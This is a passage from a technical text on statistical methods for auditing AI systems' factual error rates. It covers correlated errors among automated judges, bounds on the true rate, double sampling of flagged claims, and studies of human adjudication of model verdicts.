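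That comparison is encouraging, but it covers each test separately, so it can't show whether both tests tend to miss the same patients. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The Mantoux and Tine tests both rely on a swelling on the arm, so they may well share some errors.

An auditor could use ordinary conversations as one collection and conversations in which users reported errors as the other. Suppose 0.6% of claims are false in the first and 20% in the second. If both checkers have the example checker's error rates in both collections, the method recovers the 0.6% exactly. But if the falsehoods in the second collection are subtler and the checkers catch only 70% of them, the estimate for ordinary conversations rises to 0.9%. Using an old and a new AI system as the two collections creates the same risk.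 *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* concludes that a judge's error rates on one system cannot in general be applied to another.

### When every checker makes the same mistake

Suppose that in the example audit, 25 true claims (0.5%) contradict a wrong statement that many websites have copied. All three checkers find the statement and flag the claims. On all other claims they err independently, as before. The verdicts on these 25 claims look like verdicts on obvious falsehoods, so the model counts the claims as false. It estimates the falsehood rate at 1.08% instead of 0.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8% to 1.4% that excludes the true rate. It also overestimates the checkers' sensitivity, at 0.93 instead of 0.85.

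The verdicts of three checkers would not reveal the problem. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that with three checkers the unknowns use up all the free frequencies, leaving none to test independence. J checkers leave 2^J − 2J − 2 spare frequencies, which is six for four checkers, and the auditor can use these to test whether the model fits. But if a fourth checker of the same quality also flagged the 25 claims, a model that wrongly assumes independence would still predict the numbers of claims with two, three and four flags to within two claims each. Chance alone causes differences of that size, so the test would almost certainly miss the shared error. Egami and Shin also caution that passing such a test does not establish independence.

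Shared misses make the estimate too low. If all three checkers passed the same 10 of the 30 false claims because they believed the same misconceptions, the model would estimate the rate at about 0.4%, because the verdicts would be practically the same as for a system with only 20 false claims.

### How strongly automated judges' errors are correlated

Automated judges have learned from much of the same text, and those that search the web may read the same top results. Several recent studies have measured how often judges make the same mistakes. They express the result as an average correlation ρ between judges' errors, and convert it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

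k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to the equivalent of 2.5 judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to checking a claim against a source. The reference label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people. On a sample of 1,000 items, all nine models were wrong on 51, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them.

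Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that pick the better of two answers. Three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Ten judges built from five small open models were much less accurate, and their errors were less correlated.

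| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In the example with the copied source, the correlation between two checkers' false alarms is 0.33, which is not extreme compared with these measurements.

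Wrong reference labels may explain part of the measured correlations, because judges who answer correctly will all appear to err when the reference is wrong. If 4% of the reference labels were wrong, and three judges otherwise erred independently on about 4% of items, their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.45. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of labels at random, which barely changed the result. But they used the small open models, which err so often that a few wrong labels make little difference. Ambiguous items could also raise the correlations in Kohli's data, though where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

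Choosing models from different developers seems to do little to reduce the correlation between them. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers were about as correlated as three Gemini models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlations between models from the same developer. Like Hossain and colleagues, it also found higher correlations among more accurate models. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, another kind of automated judge. Its data could not show whether the cause was shared training, a shared habit of reading rubrics too literally or disagreement among the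 human raters.

Fitting a latent class model to correlated judges does not correct their errors. When Kohli replaced a majority vote with Dawid and Skene's method, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset, rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another, and hardly changed on two more.

### Making independence more plausible

A weaker assumption is that the checkers are independent only among claims of a similar kind. Egami and Shin let error rates vary with observed features of each text, such as its length, its difficulty or a numerical summary of its content. Checkers can then all do badly on difficult texts without violating the assumption. This would not help with the copied source, unless an observed feature of the 25 claims showed that a wrong statement about them was circulating.

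Egami and Shin also recommend grouping judges that probably share errors, such as two GPT models in one group, two Claude models in another and an open model in a third. The method allows any dependence within a group and assumes independence only between groups. The correlations across developers suggest that this grouping would often fail. They also suggest making independent human verdicts one of the groups, which seems more promising, provided the people don't see the models' verdicts. For an audit, it would also make sense to give each group different evidence, such as web search for one and a library of primary sources for another. If the library didn't contain the wrong statement, the groups would disagree on the 25 claims.

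When there is serious doubt that checkers' errors are independent, Egami and Shin advise collecting some trusted labels. The auditor can use these labels to test whether the errors coincide, or to correct the latent class estimate as prediction-powered inference corrects a judge's rate. If the items to label are chosen at random, the corrected estimate remains valid even if the errors are dependent.

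### Why rare falsehoods make the problem worse

Sensitivity can only be estimated from false claims, and a reliable system makes few of them. Walter and Irwig give a medical example in which three experienced readers examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lung lining. All three found it in 34 men, and none found it in 1,513. The model estimated the prevalence at 5.4%, which is well above the falsehood rates that developers now report. The standard error was 2.3 percentage points, but it would have been about 0.6 points if the truth about every man had been known.

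| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate (standard error) | 1.1% (0.4) | 3.5% (0.5) | 1.0% (0.3) |
| Share of cases missed (standard error) | 24% (11) | 36% (17) | 25% (12) |

The false-positive rates are quite precise because about 1,600 men were healthy, but the shares of missed cases are very uncertain because only about 90 men had the condition. Reader 2 looks worst on both measures, but Walter and Irwig note that readers 1 and 3 might instead share errors, which would produce the same result. The example audit has only 30 false claims, so even an auditor who knew the truth about every claim would measure a sensitivity of 0.85 with a standard error of 6.5 points.

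Shared errors also matter more when few claims are false. If the checkers wrongly flag the same 0.5% of claims, the estimate rises from a true rate of 20% to about 20.5%, but a true rate of 0.6% nearly doubles. To keep this bias below 0.1 percentage points, the auditor would need to know that the checkers share false alarms on fewer than one claim in a thousand. Kohli's sample of 1,000 items and the 400 on which Hossain and colleagues compared the leading models are too small to show that shared false alarms are that rare.

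### Bounds instead of a single estimate

An auditor who can't justify assuming that checkers err independently can still work out which true falsehood rates are compatible with the measured one. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, first show that verdicts alone do not rule out any falsehood rate. If the checkers flagged true and false claims equally often, the same verdicts could occur at any rate from 0% to 100%. Adding checkers does not change this, and neither does assuming that they flag false claims at least as often as true ones, because that still allows them to flag both equally often.

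Limits on the error rates make the verdicts informative. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity is at least b, then

(p + b − 1) / b ≤ π ≤ p / a

with the lower end replaced by zero if it is negative. For one checker with true-or-false verdicts, no narrower range follows from these assumptions. Take the measured rate of 1.5% in the example audit, a specificity between 0.985 and 1, and a sensitivity between 0.7 and 1. At one extreme, the checker wrongly flags 1.5% of true claims, all 75 flags are false alarms and the true rate is 0%. At the other, the checker raises no false alarms and catches only 70% of false claims, so the 75 flags imply 107 false claims, or 2.1%. The true rate lies between 0% and 2.1%.

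Narrowing the two ranges has very unequal effects:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 | 0% to 2.1% |
| 0.985 to 1 | exactly 0.85 | 0% to 1.8% |
| 0.988 to 0.992 | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.34% to 0.88% |
| exactly 0.99 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.51% to 0.72% |

Knowing the exact specificity removes most of the uncertainty, but knowing the exact sensitivity removes little of it. A lower limit of 0.985 on specificity adds almost no information, because the cap on false alarms already implies nearly the same limit. These ranges ignore sampling error. The method that Toulis applied to the Santa Clara antibody survey accounts for it, and remains valid even when the data are consistent with more than one answer.

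An auditor with several checkers can calculate a range of possible rates from each one and keep only the rates that fall within every range. This works whether or not the checkers' errors are correlated, but it requires separate limits on each checker's errors and a record of who gave which verdict. When Chen, Rambachan and Tamer used three language models to label toxic text, the range was about half as wide when they used each model's own limits as when they used only the number of votes.

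The limits on a judge's error rates usually come from trusted labels, and the resulting range for the falsehood rate is only as reliable as those labels. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends reporting a range instead of a corrected rate when the calibration data do not cover the system under test. For a new model, an auditor could widen the limits to include the judge's error rates on several older models.

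### Combining limits with human labels

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use limits of this kind to get a single estimate. Their constrained maximum-likelihood method uses the same data as prediction-powered inference and likewise treats the human labels as correct. In the notation used here, it chooses the π, Se and Sp that maximise

n₁₁ log(π·Se) + n₁₀ log(π(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − π)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − π)Sp) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

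The first four terms cover the human-labelled claims. The first subscript of n is 1 if the human label is "false", and the second is 1 if the judge flagged the claim. N₁ and N₀ count the flagged and unflagged claims without human labels, and p is the measured rate implied by π, Se and Sp. Without constraints, this is equivalent in large samples to PPI++ at its best weight. Shen and colleagues also require Se and Sp to stay within limits, normally 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human-labelled claims.

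In the earlier example with 500 trusted labels, the judge caught all 3 false claims and wrongly flagged 5 true ones. With so few false claims, the limits on sensitivity would be wide, from 0.59 to 0.97. The limits on the false-alarm rate would be about 0.7% and 1.8%. The estimate is 0.57% whether or not these limits are applied. If the sample had contained no false claims and again 5 false alarms, the estimate would be 0% either way.

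Tighter limits on the error rates from another source could help more. Fixing both rates at their correct values would cut the standard error from 0.30 to 0.18 percentage points. But wrong values would bias the estimate, and more data would not remove that bias. Shen and colleagues show that an error in the false-alarm rate matters most when failures are rare. By their formula, assuming a false-alarm rate 0.25 points too high would lower the estimate in the example audit by about 0.22 points, while assuming a sensitivity ten points too high would lower it by only about 0.05 points.

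The method was tested by estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often another model gave unsafe answers. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, a gain comparable to having about 10% more human labels. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. It lowered the mean squared error by up to 23% on the toxic comments and by more than 30% on the unsafe answers, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Both tests used weak models that probably failed far more often than once in 200 outputs. These gains might not carry over to a falsehood rate of 0.6%, where dividing 500 human-labelled claims into five groups would leave fewer than one false claim per group on average.

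## Re-checking flagged and disputed claims

When an audit produces few flags, people can re-check every one. The example audit produced 75 flags from 5,000 claims. The medical experts in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) took about six minutes to check each fact against a long text. At that speed, one reviewer could re-check the 75 flags in a working day, while checking all 5,000 claims would take 500 hours.

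Suppose careful reviewers confirm 25 of the 75 flags and reject the other 50. The estimated rate drops from 1.5% to 0.5%, close to the true 0.6%. But nobody has re-checked the 4,925 unflagged claims, four or five of which are false. Re-checking only the flagged claims removes false alarms but doesn't find missed falsehoods, so 0.5% is a lower limit on the share of the 5,000 claims that are false.

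The gap between this limit and the true rate depends on the checker's sensitivity. If the checker caught only 30% of falsehoods instead of 85%, the reviewers would confirm about 9 flags and the auditor would report 0.18%, with no sign that the checker had missed most of the falsehoods. Re-checking only the flags can lower a reported rate but never raise it, so a developer has a reason to do it and little reason to re-check unflagged claims as well.

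### Adding a sample of unflagged claims

In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein described a two-sided design called double sampling. A cheap, fallible method classifies a large sample, an expensive and accurate one classifies a random part of it, and the estimate combines the two. When falsehoods are rare, it helps to divide the claims by their first verdict. The auditor re-checks every flag and a random sample of the unflagged claims, then weights the sample up to represent all the unflagged claims:

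π̂ = c/n + (u/n) × (k/m)

Here n is the number of claims in the audit, c the number of confirmed flags and u the number of unflagged claims. The reviewers re-check m of the unflagged claims and find k of those m false.

Suppose the reviewers in the example audit re-check 600 unflagged claims, so that each stands for about eight. If they find no falsehoods, the estimate stays at 0.5%, but at 95% confidence up to 0.5% of the unflagged claims could still be false, which puts the one-sided upper limit for the overall rate near 1.0%. If they find one, the estimate is 0.5% + 0.985 × 1/600, or 0.66%, and the upper limit is near 1.3%. With the example checker, about 58% of such samples would contain no falsehoods and 32% would contain exactly one.

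| Unflagged claims re-checked | Estimate if none is false | Upper limit | Estimate if one is false | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50% | 1.48% | 0.83% | 2.05% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 0.99% | 0.66% | 1.28% |
| 1,200 | 0.50% | 0.75% | 0.58% | 0.89% |
| 2,400 | 0.50% | 0.62% | 0.54% | 0.69% |

The limits in the table treat the 25 confirmed falsehoods as fixed, so they apply only to these 5,000 claims. Limits for everything the system writes would be slightly wider. Nearly all of the width comes from the unflagged sample. One more falsehood among the 600 claims in that sample would add 0.16 percentage points to the estimate, while one more confirmed flag would add 0.02.

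This design uses 675 reviews and has a standard error of about 0.16 points, including sampling error from drawing the 5,000 claims. Trusted labels on 675 randomly chosen claims would give a standard error of about 0.30 points if used alone, or 0.26 with PPI++. The divided design is more precise because it covers all 75 flagged claims, which contain most of the falsehoods, while a random 675 would include only about ten flagged claims.

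The weighting also magnifies the reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly reject 0.5% of true claims, they will mark about three true claims among the 600 as false, which adds half a percentage point to the estimate. Every apparent falsehood in the unflagged sample therefore deserves another review.

Auditors who concentrate on suspicious claims must weight their results to estimate an overall error rate. *DeepFact* sampled sentences from AI-written research reports, drawing more of the important ones and more of those that an automated checker had rejected. Excluding errors that the researchers planted, 27% of the sentences in its test set are unsupported, but because of this sampling, the figure is a poor guide to how often such reports are wrong.

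### Who is right when checkers disagree

Researchers often re-examine disagreements between an automated checker and people to decide which to trust. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 for SAFE, a program that splits an answer into single facts and has a language model search Google for evidence on each. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. OpenAI used a similar inspection to conclude that its GPT-5 grader found more real errors than people did.

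SAFE's accuracy can't be calculated from its 76% win rate alone, because nobody re-checked the facts on which SAFE and the crowdworkers agreed. If all the shared verdicts were right, SAFE was right about 93% of the time (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%). If both were wrong on a tenth of the facts they agreed on, the figure is 86%. The test by itself shows only that SAFE's accuracy is between 21% and 93%.

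The win rate also depends on the opponent. Suppose the example checker competes with a person who has the same sensitivity but wrongly flags 3% of true claims. They would disagree on about 200 of the 5,000 claims. The checker would be right on 74% of those, but two in three of all its flags would still be false alarms.

A checker's accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another. *DeepFact* ran SAFE with GPT-4.1 on 621 sentences from research reports, and SAFE judged only 55.9% of them correctly. It accepted just 41% of the supported sentences, because checkers of this type read short search excerpts and often answer "unsupported" when the search fails.

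*DeepFact* also re-examined disagreements between its own checker and the labels in older datasets. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the checker contradicted 90 of 200 labels. Experts re-labelled 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. But they could use language models, so they may have made some of the same errors as the checker.

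On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the checker contradicted 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of these cases, the dataset's evidence did not support its own label. Experts could not settle 7 of the other 17, and they preferred the checker's explanation in only 4 of the remaining 10. *DeepFact* estimates the checker's accuracy at 94.7%. That figure counts all 159 agreed cases and the 12 unsupported labels as correct for the checker, and assumes that experts would have preferred its explanation in four in ten of the unsettled cases. Counting only the agreed cases and the 4 in which experts preferred the checker's explanation would give 87%. Reviewing just the cases where a checker disagrees with a set of labels can only raise its measured accuracy.

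Verdicts that annotators agree on are sometimes wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained 18 annotators to compare answers with long source texts. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time. In the first round of labelling, more annotators joined only when the first two disagreed, so that round could not catch errors the first two shared.

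### Adjudicators who see a model's reasons

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two collections of machine-written news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Experts had already labelled whether each summary was faithful to its article. The researchers had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same summaries, give reasons and quote any unsupported words. Two team members then reviewed cases where the label and the two models did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The reviewers worked separately at first, but both saw the original label and everything the models had written.

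When both models disagreed with the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval. The published breakdown also shows that the reviewers found hallucinations more often when a model had identified a specific error. In 101 of the 141 cases, at least one model had quoted a passage and explained what was wrong with it, and the reviewers found a hallucination in 94 of them. In the other 40, only the original label indicated a hallucination, with no reason given, and the reviewers found one in 13. When one model reported a hallucination but the other model and the original label did not, the reviewers agreed with the first model in 29 of 34 cases.

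The models may have been right most of the time, but a detailed accusation may also persuade people when it is wrong. The study can't separate these explanations because every reviewer saw the models' reasons. The rule for deadlocks also favoured the models. If the two reviewers still disagreed after discussion, the decision went to a majority of five votes, one each for the two reviewers, the two models and the original label. The reviewers' votes cancelled out, so the models always won when they agreed with each other.

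Adjudication raised the share of hallucinated summaries from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to an estimated 20.5% in SummEval. Atasoy and colleagues accepted the label whenever both models agreed with it, so the new figures still exclude hallucinations that all three missed.

### Errors that every first reader missed

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, 140 of them from a prompt designed to introduce an error. A mix of medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers first judged each answer section by section, and GPT-5 then searched the same sections for factual errors. Doctors then adjudicated 834 sections, and fact-checkers who had passed a skills test on the recruitment site Prolific adjudicated the same 834 separately. In nearly all of these sections, either the first readers had disagreed or only GPT-5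 had found an error.

The doctors found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596. The first readers had disagreed on 402 sections and had found errors in another 8 that GPT-5 passed. Even if the doctors found errors in all 410 of these, that leaves at least 282 sections with errors that every first reader had passed, and no majority vote among the first readers could have found those. Measured against labels that included the adjudicators' verdicts, a typical first reader caught only about one error in five.

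The choice of reference labels greatly changed how accurate GPT-5's flags appeared. On sections where the first readers all agreed, only 2% of its flags counted as correct when judged against those readers' verdict, but 90% did once the doctors' verdicts were added. GPT-5 also missed errors that the adjudicators confirmed, so it could not replace the human readers.

Some of the errors the first readers "missed" reflect the doctors' broader definition of an error. The first readers were told not to verify references, while the doctors could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Even so, the doctors reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments.

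Each doctor judged a section before and after reading comments on it, and the comments clearly changed some verdicts. GPT-5 had written about half of the comments and the first readers the rest. The doctors found an error in 65% of their judgments at first and in another 20% after reading the comments. In 12% of judgments, they had initially wanted to do more research. After reading the comments, they found errors in nearly all of these cases, although the task required no research. For the question they answered, they had to assume that the comments were correct, so the increase shows only what would follow if the comments were true.

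Cecil and Freedman caution that the adjudicators saw only sections with some sign of an error, so nobody knows how often they would agree on a random sample. When two doctors reviewed the same section, they agreed in 92 of 114 cases, but in only two of those 92 did they agree that the section had no error. Most sections that both the first readers and GPT-5 had passed were not reviewed again, so any errors in them remain uncounted.

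### Safeguards for adjudicators and their costs

Hiding the first verdict prevents reviewers from deferring to it. In the example audit, the auditor could shuffle the 75 flagged claims among the 600 unflagged ones and remove the checker's verdicts and reasons. Evidence is mixed on how much reasons mislead people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), model-written explanations made people worse at noticing wrong answers, and retrieved passages offered a better balance of speed and accuracy.

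*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested 208 crowdworkers on fact-checking with different combinations of explanations and evidence. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the evidence to recognise misleading explanations. Showing reviewers the evidence therefore seems safer than showing them only an explanation.

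A fully blinded reviewer, who never sees the checker's evidence, may overlook the same error as the first readers. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators saw the model's output only after recording their own judgment. An auditor who follows this order can count how many verdicts change and in which direction. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead gives reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so they have to choose between them rather than accept a single suggestion.

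Secretly mixing in claims with known answers shows whether reviewers are finding errors. *DeepFact* hid such claims among the sentences it gave to PhD-level specialists, where they made up a quarter of each batch. Most were real sentences altered to introduce an error. Working alone in their own fields, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly. After they reviewed verdicts and reasons from three successively stronger automated checkers, their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

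Because the correct answers were known, these rounds also measured how often the checker persuaded the specialists to change their verdicts. In the first round, the specialists corrected 32 of 40 wrong verdicts when the checker was right, and abandoned 4 of 23 right verdicts when it was wrong. Both were initially wrong on another 16 claims, and the specialists corrected none of those verdicts.

However, 120 of the 143 hidden test claims contained a planted error, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 84%. An audit of a reliable system also needs many known-true test claims, because reviewers' false alarms can distort the estimate more than their misses. If known-answer claims again made up a quarter of the work, the example audit would need 225 of them in addition to its 675 re-checks. If two reviewers each spent six minutes on every claim, checking all 900 would take a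 total of 180 hours. At the rates Cecil and Freedman paid, this would cost about $5,400 for fact-checkers or $23,400 for doctors, before the cost of preparing the test claims and settling disagreements.

Six minutes may be too low, since *DeepFact* used more than 400 expert-hours to label 944 sentences, or about 25 minutes each over all rounds. On its test set, the first labelling took most of the effort, and the three later rounds together took about a third.

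Requiring a written reason and a source slows reviewers further, but it probably makes them more careful. Among Cecil and Freedman's first readers, the medical professionals did not have to look anything up, and they caught 12% of the errors that doctors later confirmed. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source per answer. The students caught 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups read different sections, so the gap may have other causes. Written reasons also help later reviewers. *DeepFact* found many disputes over ExpertQA hard to settle because the dataset did not explain its labels.

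An "unresolved" verdict spares reviewers from guessing, but they can also use it to avoid hard cases. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* therefore kept the labels for unclear and unevaluable claims only when all three annotators had chosen them, and two more people discussed and settled the remaining conflicts. This produces more definite labels but may hide real uncertainty. In the example audit, five unresolved flags would widen the range of possible estimates by 0.1 percentage points. A single unresolved claim in the unflagged sample would widen it by 0.16 points, so the auditor should spend extra effort on that sample first.

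Reviewers who work for the developer may feel pressure to reject flags, and the developer may choose which verdicts to re-check. Outside reviewers avoid this, although they cost more and may not have access to private conversations. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) argue in *NewsBench* that AI developers are poorly placed to evaluate their own systems. Their organisation, Forum AI, had experts set standards for answers about the news and then built automated judges to apply them. But the judge of factual claims runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest false-claim rate of the four models tested, at 0.85%, compared with 3.07% to 4.30% for the others. This does not show that the judge was biased, but an independent organisation can still depend on a developer's model.

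### Truth or a single standard

There is good evidence that adjudication can bring labels closer to the truth. The specialists in *DeepFact* became more accurate on questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so they were not merely coming to agree with one another or with a machine. When the error is a wrong dose or an invented citation, a reviewer with better evidence can correct a hasty verdict, and other people can check the correction.

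The opposite view is that adjudication often just replaces several standards with one. In *NewsBench*, experts who checked factual claims had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 on the test set, and Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in how strictly people applied the rules. For example, experts checking the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem could agree on what governments had said but differ on whether that amounted to "most". A senior expert then settled the label, which made it consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

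Senior fact-checkers also reviewed more than 200 claims that the *NewsBench* judge had flagged but the experts had marked true. They concluded that 60% of the flags were right or pointed to a meaningful ambiguity. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. But the written rule was to mark ambiguous claims true, so a flag on an ambiguous claim still counts as a false alarm. Wilde and colleagues do not report how many of the 60% were plainly right, so readers cannot tell how much a stricter or more lenient rule would change the published rates.

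Agreement among adjudicators doesn't show which of the two views is right. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, second reviewers with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first reviewers, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Recording why each verdict changed is more informative. Suppose the reviewers in the example audit rejected 40 flags because they found evidence that the claims were true, and another 10 because they read the wording more generously than the checker had. The confirmed rate would be 0.5% on the generous reading and 0.7% on the strict one, and the auditor could publish both.
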